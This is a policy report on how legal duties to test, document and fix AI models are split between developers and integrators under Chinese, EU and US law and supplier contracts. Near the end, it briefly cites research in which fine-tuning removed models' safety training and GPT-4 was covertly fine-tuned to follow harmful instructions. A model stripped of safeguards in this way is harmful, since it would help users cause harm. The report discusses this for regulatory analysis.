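This works reasonably well for a company that changes its own model, but less well for an integrator whose supplier makes the change. If a carmaker's assistant called "deepseek-flash" when DeepSeek switched the model behind that name, the carmaker would be a provider whose model had just received an update, possibly an important one, and it would need to know about the update to assess it. Yet the standard does not require the supplier of a hosted model to warn its customers. Sabio recommends that integrators' contracts require suppliers to give notice of model changes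 and help with regulators' questions. Sabio also warns that a new model, knowledge source or agent function can require an updated registration, a new one or even a full filing.

The public record shows few model updates. In September and October 2026, the CAC counted 133 new filings and only one existing filing whose details had changed. More than 1,100 services already had a filing, and their developers surely updated more than one model in those two months. Most updates probably don't count as a change to the filing, so a filing number is little help in identifying which version a product is running.

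A new kind of device can count as a change. Apple filed its Apple Intelligence service for iPhones in July 2026 and extended the filing to iPads and MacBooks in November, according to Ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). Apple, the integrator, went through the full procedure itself, and its Shanghai subsidiary holds the filing, although Alibaba supported the training of the Chinese model and supplies its own Qwen model for some functions.

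The clearest duty to deliver a fix applies to models that run on the user's device. Under the 2025 standard, a provider that finds a security flaw in such a model should repair it promptly, for example by sending a patch. The provider must also send new safety settings and keyword lists when the device is online and, after a major update, remind users several times if they haven't updated for a long time. These rules would suit a small model stored in a car or phone. But if the fault comes from the original open weights, the integrator may have to wait for the upstream developer to correct them, or retrain its own copy.

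Carmakers must also follow vehicle rules. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and software updates for connected cars. Carmakers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry. If an update is meant to remove a safety defect, the carmaker must also treat it as a recall and file a recall plan with the market regulator.

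These rules fit a hosted model less well than an assistant whose software is in the car, because the supplier can replace a hosted model on its server without sending anything to the car. Suppose a new model starts to send the lane-assist command too readily. If the carmaker blocks the command with new vehicle software, it must file the update and perhaps a recall. If the supplier quietly corrects the model instead, it is unclear whether anyone has to file anything, even though the cars behaved dangerously before the correction.

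### The register and the scale of the wave

The CAC publishes new totals every couple of months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, including 446 filings and 330 registrations made that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) give later totals.

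| Date | Filed services | Registered applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

Registrations are growing faster than filings, with 224 added in September and October 2026, but the register still contains more filed services than registered applications. If a typical filed model were built into dozens of public products, and each product had its own entry, registered applications would far outnumber filed services. They don't, partly because integrators such as Apple file their own services, so the count of filed services includes many finished products. Many other products probably have no entry.

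Beijing's figures suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the city's leading AI companies had served more than 30,000 institutions across the country. The city had registered 147 applications. Many of those institutions, like many of the nearly 100 hospitals in Rest of World's count, presumably use AI only internally and don't need to register. Others may use a product that its supplier has already registered. The comparison can't show how many institutions broke the rules, but it does show that a regulator could find little of this AI use by searching the register.

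Registration also varies by region. Beijing had 352 registered applications by 19 November 2026, 106 of them newly announced, according to Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). In April, Beijing had at least three times as many as Guangdong, the home province of Tencent and BYD, which had 47 according to a headline carried with Yicai's *北京市新增2款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Companies in Guangdong may more often run and file their own models, and local offices may differ in how actively they look for unregistered products.

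Regulators enforce the rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC took action over more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI. The campaign treats a missing filing or registration as a violation, Sabio reports, but it also covers other offences, so it is unknown how many of the 14,000 products were unregistered. At the end of August 2026, the register had 1,843 entries in total.

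A public product has to display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its details page. According to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), Beijing also reminds companies to label AI-generated content. The integrator has to check the labels in its own product, because a label added by the model's supplier may be lost when a user downloads or exports a file. The display rule is useful if a model is found to be faulty, since anyone can see whether a product uses it. But the rule requires only the model's name, not its version, so people couldn't tell whether the product had received the fix.

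The CAC has also begun to distinguish kinds of product in its register. Since July 2026 it has reported ten filings for AI that runs on phones and, in the autumn, one for a service with human-like interaction. Separate interim measures for human-like AI services took effect in July, as Merits & Tree notes. Under these measures, a carmaker whose assistant plays the role of a companion might have duties that would not apply to an ordinary voice assistant.

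### The 2025 guidelines for government bodies

The CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published guidelines for the use of large models in government in October 2025. By then Longgang and Futian had been using their models for about eight months. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026) is an English translation. The two agencies describe the text as a "basic reference" for government departments, and it contains no penalties, so it is mostly advice. The exception is a reminder that departments which provide AI services must comply with the Interim Measures, including the already binding duties to file and to assess safety.

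For general uses, such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should adopt only models that have a filing and are proven on the market. For specialised uses, such as law enforcement or predicting market risks, they may train a model on expert knowledge and their own data. This is understandable, because a general model may lack the knowledge needed for work such as tax inspection. But it means that departments are most likely to run a derivative, which the upstream developer has never tested, for the most sensitive uses.

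The guidelines go further on testing than the 2025 standard. Before launch, a department should test the model's algorithms and output, the application's functions, the configuration and the data attached to the model, and check for security weaknesses. If Futian followed this advice for an assistant that answers questions about benefits, it would test the assistant with the district's own documents in place. An outdated benefits rule in those documents would then count as a fault, even if the model itself worked correctly. However, the guidelines set no pass mark and don't require departments to publish the results or use an independent tester.

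The guidelines are also less clear about what comes after launch. Under the guidelines, departments should regularly update the underlying model, the safety measures and the knowledge base, and monitor accuracy and risks in real time. The guidelines do not expressly call for repeating the full set of tests after each update. A department could follow them fully while replacing its model every few months and relying on monitoring to catch any new mistakes. If the service answers residents' questions, residents could receive wrong answers before anyone noticed.

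Under the guidelines, AI should only support officials' work, and departments that offer AI services to the public must have a procedure for checking content. They can choose suitable measures, such as human review, automatic checks or a comparison of several models' answers, so human review is not required in every case. Comparing answers is less reliable if the models learned from similar data or all receive the same outdated document. Departments should also display a warning about the service's limitations. They should keep logs and audit them regularly, which would help them find out later which part of a system had failed.

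Under the guidelines, governments at county level and below should, in principle, use the models and computing power of the government above them instead of building their own. Urban districts such as Longgang and Futian rank at county level in China, so the guidelines discourage districts from running independent projects like their earlier ones, unless the projects use the city's resources. Provinces should set up shared platforms and keep a single inventory of their computing power, models and datasets.

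This advice may do more than the testing rules to get fixes into government products. A province that runs one model for all its counties can correct it once, and its inventory should show where else the model is in use. With hundreds of separate copies of R1, someone would have to notice the new version, install it and test it for each copy. But a bad update to the shared model could reach every county office on the same day.

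## What European and American law and supplier contracts require

In China, most duties fall on whoever offers a service to the public. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides duties between the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer, and the provider of the finished product, which the Act calls an AI system. The rules for models already apply, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules that would require product providers to test and repair their products.

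### What a developer must tell integrators in the EU

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text, a model provider has to write documentation for integrators and keep it up to date. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of product it can go into
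- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and the methods of distribution
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, where applicable

The list does not include test results. The developer must record how it tested the model and what it found in a separate file, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request. A carmaker could therefore be told the model's maximum input length and licence, but not how often it makes the wrong tool call. The carmaker could argue that nobody can have a good understanding of the model's limitations without that figure, and the developer could reply that Article 53 protects its trade secrets. According to *Regulating autonomous and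 agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), commercial confidentiality is also the most likely reason why knowledge of risks stays with one company in the supply chain.

Some legal commentary overstates the duty. Annex XII does not require performance benchmarks, but *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) likens the documentation to a model card that includes them, along with known failure modes. It also quotes Article 53 as requiring developers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but Article 53 does not contain those words.

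Article 53 also sets no notice period for changes. A developer that replaces a hosted model has to update the documentation, but an integrator could get the new model and the new documentation on the same day.

An integrator that gets no documentation can complain using the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (31 July 2026). It has to identify itself, show that it builds on the model and explain which rule the developer broke. That may be awkward for a small company that depends on the developer.

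The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, from the digital policy project CADE. The legal texts show what developers must give integrators, but not how many integrators have received it.

### Open models and the most powerful models

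A developer doesn't owe integrators this documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) specifies that the usage information must cover at least the model's capabilities, limitations, and input and output types. The developer may sell optional services alongside the model, as long as the model itself stays free. DeepSeek's R1 probably qualifies because it is free to download under the MIT License, even though DeepSeek also sells access to hosted models.

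The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU market as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek reported that V3, the basis of R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

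6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold, and R1's additional training was small by comparison. R1 is outside the class unless the Commission designates it, which it can do for models below the threshold. R1 also doesn't have to comply until 2 August 2027, the deadline that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives for models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. EU law therefore gives very little help to integrators of R1, the model behind the 2025 wave.

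*Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, adds four duties for the developer of a model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's use. It must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

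These duties do not require the developer to test each integrator's product, which would be impossible with thousands of them. Article 55 also does not require the developer to send incident reports to integrators. If a fault in a hosted model causes an injury through one company's product, the developer has to tell the authorities, but other companies using the same model may have to rely on updated documentation or a voluntary warning.

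### The one-third rule

An integrator that changes a model can become the provider of a new one. The Act doesn't specify how large the change has to be, so the Commission proposed in its 2025 guidelines that the change must significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

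For V3, a third of the original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. A carmaker that fine-tuned all of V3 on a billion tokens of service dialogues would use about 2.2 × 10^20, or one five-thousandth of that. It would need almost five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

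A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The latter is about 33 times lower than the figure for V3, so a developer that keeps its training figures secret can lower the threshold at which its customers become model providers.

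Computing power is convenient to use because companies can calculate it before they start, but it is a poor measure of safety, since a short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The Commission's broader test might cover such a change if it significantly raised systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third figure as the condition itself, so a company that stays below it has good reason to think the obligations do not apply.

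Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new model does too, and the modifier takes on the Article 55 duties. For fine-tuning through an API, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier. A carmaker that uploads training examples to a supplier's server might then not count as the modifier.

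A company can also become a model provider without doing any training. Suppose a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU market, but a carmaker builds it into an assistant and sells the car there anyway. The Commission then considers the carmaker the model's provider, and the carmaker would have to document training it never carried out. If the developer has not ruled out the EU, it remains the provider, even if it never dealt with a European customer.

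### A company that adds a prompt and documents

An imaginary Danish energy company builds a customer service chatbot on a hosted model. It writes a system prompt and connects the model to a store of tariffs and contract terms. It uses no training computation, so the one-third rule doesn't make it a model provider. It is the provider of an AI system, because it offers the chatbot under its own name.

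In December 2026, the company has to design the chatbot so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It generally also has to mark the generated text in a form that software can detect. The marking duty began on 2 December for systems already on the market before August 2026. The company must also support its staff's understanding of AI and avoid practices the AI Act prohibits. The Act does not require it to check whether the chatbot quotes the right tariff.

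Most products are in a similar position. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, 85% of AI systems were expected to face no requirements under it, according to an older Commission Q&A. Other laws, such as consumer law, still apply.

Suppose the company changes the prompt, swaps the tariffs for job descriptions and uses the same model to rank job applicants. It still hasn't trained anything, but recruitment is a use the Act classifies as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to manage the system's risks, test it before launch against measures chosen in advance, keep technical documentation and correct the system if it breaks the rules. A new prompt and new documents can therefore change an integrator's duties far more than extensive fine-tuning can.

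The company can't avoid this by starting with a ready-made chatbot. Under Article 25, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, anyone becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they give an existing system a new, high-risk purpose, put their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modify one. The chatbot's original provider then has to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. This is much closer to what a tester needs than what Annex XII requires. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

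Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads R1 for a recruitment system would therefore apparently need an agreement with DeepSeek, and R1's MIT License contains no promise of help. It is hard to see how thousands of companies that have never contacted DeepSeek would get such an agreement.

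### What applies now and what the EU postponed

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It sets later compliance dates, which are listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the regulation. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, so companies would have had to prove that they complied before the standards were finished.

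| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform integrators | Model provider | In force; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risk and report incidents | Provider of a model with systemic risk | In force, with the same extra time for older models |
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark generated content | Mostly the integrator | In force |
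| Test, document and correct a system for a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment | Integrator | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Do the same for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Integrator | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Make a written agreement about a high-risk system | Integrator and model supplier | Postponed to the same two dates |

The regulation also adds fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to make a written agreement, but those duties have been postponed too.

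A system on the market before its compliance date must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Cooley reads this rule as applying to a type of product, so a manufacturer could keep selling new units of an unchanged design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The regulation doesn't specify whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. The Commission was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Until this is settled, an integrator might put off switching to a safer model because doing so could bring an old product under the new rules.

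One duty that took effect on 2 December 2026 does cover the added layers. The EU now prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and also those where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, suggests safeguards that include prompt design, output controls and filters. An integrator that adds an image generator to its app therefore needs to know how the finished app behaves, even if the developer has already tested the model.

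Supervision can also be split between authorities. The AI Office generally supervises both the model and the product if one company makes both. If an integrator uses another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the product, so an investigator who finds a fault in the Danish chatbot may need another authority's help to find out whether the model caused it.

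### Cars and medical devices

The AI Act does little directly for the driver who asks an assistant to switch off lane assist. Motor vehicles are on a separate list of products exempt from most of the Act's high-risk rules. Instead, the Commission must take those rules into account when it writes future vehicle legislation. Existing vehicle approval rules require carmakers to have a system for managing software updates and to assess whether an update affects approved parts of the car. As in China, rules written for software in the car are harder to apply to a model that changes on another company's server.

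Medical devices are on the list to which the high-risk rules will apply directly. For these devices, it matters whether the AI is a "safety component". Under the July amendments, a system that only assists users or adds convenience is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is. An assistant that explains the menu on an infusion pump could be a convenience. If it can also change the dose, the manufacturer will struggle to justify calling it one. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

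### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets out companies' obligations before and after launch. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) determines who must compensate people hurt by a defective product. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to pass national laws to implement it. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so two cars of the same model could fall under different rules.

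The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove negligence. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a remote server. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider how people can be expected to use the product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also consider its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale.

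Suppose a car from 2027 has an assistant that calls a hosted model. After the supplier updates it, the model starts sending the lane-assist command at the wrong moment, and a driver is injured. The driver can claim against the carmaker, and may also be able to claim against the model's supplier as the manufacturer of a defective component that the carmaker chose to build in. If both are liable, the driver can claim full compensation from either.

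The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the design of the car, for example because the carmaker gave the model a badly designed command. The dispute would then depend on the system prompt, the tool definitions and the logs. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the driver shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court can presume the one that is unproven.

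A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Another company's updates count as within its control if it authorises or consents to them. A carmaker whose software calls a model by a name such as "deepseek-flash", knowing that the supplier can change the model behind that name, has arguably consented to those changes. If the carmaker pins a specific version, it avoids unexpected updates but becomes more exposed to a claim that it failed to install a necessary update.

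The directive creates no general duty to issue updates, and it doesn't make a manufacturer responsible when an owner fails to install one. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. A customer who overpays because the Danish chatbot quoted the wrong tariff would have to claim under a different law.

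The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for its defects. The exemption would probably cover a hobbyist's fine-tuned open-weight model. DeepSeek's position is less clear, because it gives R1 away but also runs a business on its models.

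### American laws on frontier models

American state laws on frontier models impose heavy duties on a few developers and almost none on integrators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, about 30 times the estimated training compute for V3. The heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

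These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

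An integrator can read the published reports, but the California law doesn't entitle it to technical help or advance warning of a model change. The law's definition of "catastrophic" requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. One fatal crash caused by a car assistant would fall far below the threshold, whichever layer was at fault.

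California places duties on some integrators through a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which also took effect in January 2026. It applies to the operator that offers the chatbot, whoever made the model. The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think they are talking to a person, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Users harmed by a violation can sue. Chatbots used only for customer service are exempt.

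### When an injured person can sue the model's supplier

For most other products, American developers and integrators are subject to ordinary liability law, which varies by state. Many courts draw on a rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially helped integrate it into the product and that integration made the product defective. A supplier that only sold a sound component is normally not liable for what the buyer built with it.

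The main chatbot case to test this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI, its app for conversations with fictional characters. She also sued Google, arguing that it had contributed technology to the app's underlying model. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. It treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. It also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as a component manufacturer.

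The decision has limited weight as a precedent. At that stage, a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the model was defective or how much Google had done to integrate it. Google's ties to Character.AI were also unusually close, so a developer that has only published weights or sold API access on standard terms could argue that its case is different.

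The rule could also discourage developers from giving useful help. If a developer's engineers help a carmaker design its prompt and test its commands, the product will probably be safer, but the developer becomes easier to sue because it took part in the integration. A developer that gives no such help has a stronger defence, unless the model itself is defective.

Many other chatbot lawsuits don't raise the component question, because the defendant made both the model and the app. One example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a family brought over their son's conversations with ChatGPT. Blycha and colleagues explain that California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns the safeguards in OpenAI's own development and testing. The case may help establish what care a developer owes the public, but not how a developer and an integrator should share responsibility.

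In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal court let a claim proceed that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. Rejected job applicants may therefore be able to sue the supplier under discrimination law. In Canada, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer's claim did not depend on who had supplied the technology.

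### Licences and usage policies

Supplier contracts cover some of what these laws leave out, mostly by placing duties on the customer. The MIT License for DeepSeek's R1 is the shortest, and its only condition is that copies include the copyright and licence notice. DeepSeek provides the model "as is", without any warranty, and accepts no liability for claims or damage.

The lack of a warranty has more to do with open weights than with DeepSeek, since OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also disclaims warranties. For hosted models, DeepSeek's platform terms make the integrator responsible for its own system. The American suppliers attach more detailed conditions.

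OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, credit, medical care, essential government services and the safety components of products. A carmaker that let the model switch off lane assist without human review might therefore break its contract. OpenAI's terms also make customers responsible for checking that outputs are accurate and suitable for their purpose. Its guide for developers recommends, but does not require, adversarial testing of the finished application.

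Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a business that offers a chatbot to the public to tell users that they are talking to AI. For certain consumer uses, including legal, medical, financial and employment advice or decisions, a qualified professional must review the output before it reaches the consumer, and the business must disclose that AI helped to produce it. This goes beyond what EU law currently requires of many such products.

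Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 bars automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights in areas such as employment, health care, housing and social welfare, unless a human supervises them. It also forbids customers to deceive people by presenting generated content as solely a human's work. Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibit its use in clinical practice or for medical advice, so a hospital would need another product or different terms for those uses.

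These policies require human review more clearly than they require a test before launch. A doctor can catch a wrong medical answer if there is time to read it, but review does little for a voice assistant that has to reply within seconds. In that case, the company would need to find the fault in advance. The policies set no common pass mark, so two companies could both claim to have checked the same model after doing very different amounts of work.

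A supplier of a hosted model can suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, but it may not know whether a doctor reviewed an answer or an app displayed a notice. The policy sets obligations for the customer and gives it no right to have a particular fault corrected. A customer that wants test results, warning of changes or a deadline for repairs has to negotiate them, which a large carmaker can do more easily than a small clinic.

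These contracts also cannot take away an injured person's rights under the Product Liability Directive. An injured driver can still claim against the carmaker, and possibly against DeepSeek. But if the carmaker compensates the driver, the disclaimer in the MIT License may prevent it from recovering any of that money from DeepSeek.

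## Theoretical arguments about where obligations should fall

Legal scholars, computer scientists and software developers disagree about whether safety duties should fall mainly on the model's developer, on the companies that build it into products, or on both. Their arguments can help predict how companies might respond to a rule, but they are not evidence of how companies actually behave.

### The accountability horizon

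*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, introduced the "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company no longer knows who is involved or what they do. Neumann and colleagues apply the idea to system prompts and consider each company's limited view a structural problem as well as a technical one. Better testing software would not solve it, because another company has the missing information.

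The carmaker from the earlier example knows who supplies its model, and the supplier knows that the carmaker has an account. But the carmaker may not know which filters the supplier has added, and the supplier may not know that the model can now switch off lane assist. When a district office has downloaded R1, DeepSeek does not even know that the office is using it.

A duty to share information would help only in part, because a law can force a supplier to hand over existing test results but not information that nobody has. Reed and colleagues point out that a company may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks come from the combination of several companies' technologies and appear only in use.

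The horizon could also become an excuse, because it seems unfair to blame companies for something they couldn't see, even though they partly choose how far they see. A carmaker can refuse to buy a model without test results, and a supplier can make incident reports a condition of access. It is unclear how often companies set such conditions. Cen and colleagues note that researchers have done more to describe these supply chains in theory than to document relationships between real companies.

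### The case for duties on upstream developers

Williams and colleagues worry that if a law leads a developer to train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, another company could undo that training. They call anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's model a "downstream developer". The term includes companies that add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps, but not companies that use a model as it is. Geely, with its distilled models, is clearly covered. A carmaker that adds only a short prompt probably isn't, and one that connects the model to dozens of vehicle functions is a borderline case.

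Modifications can raise risk by weakening safeguards. Researchers have cheaply removed models' safety training while keeping most of their abilities. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API to follow harmful instructions. Another experiment showed that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken safeguards. A carmaker that trains a model on its service dialogues could therefore make it less safe by accident.

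Modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of improvements made after the original training, such as better prompting and tool use. Most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so a company could make such a change and stay far below the European Commission's one-third threshold.

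There is much less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a downstream modification caused harm, perhaps because the link is hard to prove. Modified image generators have made deepfakes more realistic, but it is usually unknown whether a particular deepfake came from a modified model.

These companies would be difficult to regulate directly because there are so many of them. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from just over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. A regulator could not examine them all closely. Small companies might leave the market, or ignore the rules because they expect no inspection. Some might be unable to comply because they can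 access the model only through an API.

Williams and colleagues therefore expect duties on upstream developers to be necessary. These companies are fewer than the integrators and have more money and expertise. Before release, they could test how easily others can remove the safeguards, and leave a safety margin for later improvements. They could also screen customers, monitor fine-tuning and tell integrators which changes are dangerous.

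The article acknowledges that developers might protect themselves by banning useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods. Many of the measures would also be impractical for open models such as R1, although DeepSeek could still test how easily its safeguards can be removed and publish the results.

For this reason, Williams and colleagues also allow for duties further down the chain. They would begin with voluntary guidance, under which developers would label versions clearly and integrators would report incidents. If serious harm continued, regulators could add binding duties for some companies that modify an already regulated model. These duties would apply if a company knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or otherwise had reason to believe that its modification could create an unacceptable risk. The company would have to register and show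 that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

This proposal suits dangerous abilities better than everyday product faults. A duty to foresee mistakes would do little to prevent a chatbot from quoting the wrong tariff or an assistant from explaining the wrong dashboard symbol, because the upstream developer has never seen the tariff or the manual.

### Responsibility follows control

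DeepSeek's platform terms make integrators responsible for their own systems, and there is a respectable argument behind that position: a developer can't answer for choices it doesn't make. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, defends a more demanding version in *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on the website dri.es. People decide which data and tools a model can use and whether someone must approve its actions. Buytaert would hold each of them responsible for the decisions they control:

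- the model's developer for training, testing and release
- the site that distributes the model for information about its origin and the integrity of its files
- the product's builder for permissions, human approval and logs
- the user for deliberate misuse

Drupal's practice shows why the original developer still has some obligations. Anyone can copy Drupal's code, and its developers are not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with it. But when someone reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team keeps the report confidential while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix with a warning to site owners. The team can't install the fix on their sites. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek would not have to update every copy of R1, but it would have to handle reports of faults and announce corrections.

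*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends that rules target uses and their impact rather than technical specifications, and that they cover the entire chain of risk for each use. The same rules would then apply to a lane-assist command whether the carmaker used a small distilled model or the full R1.

The main weakness of a rule based on control is that the company with control over a problem often isn't the one that knows about it. The carmaker can block the lane-assist command, but it has no reason to until it learns that the model sends the command too readily. The developer may have already heard about the problem from another customer. A company can also give up control, as a developer does when it publishes a model's weights, and it would be odd if that developer then had fewer responsibilities than one that kept its model on its own servers.

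Buytaert partly answers the second objection by holding developers responsible for the decision to release a model. Buytaert would also let governments block a release, but only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level.

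Reed and colleagues deal better with the first objection. They would allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. These factors give an investigator useful questions, but the answers may point to different companies. In the lane-assist case, the developer contributed the fault and perhaps knew about it, while the carmaker had the easiest way to prevent the harm. Someone would still have to decide how much each factor counts.

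### A game between a developer and an integrator

These arguments mostly leave out how one company reacts when the law places a duty on another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this reaction in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. They conclude that a weak safety rule that applies only to integrators can make the finished product less safe than having no rule.

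Laufer compares AI safety to food safety in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a 2026 essay for Fast Company Middle East. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

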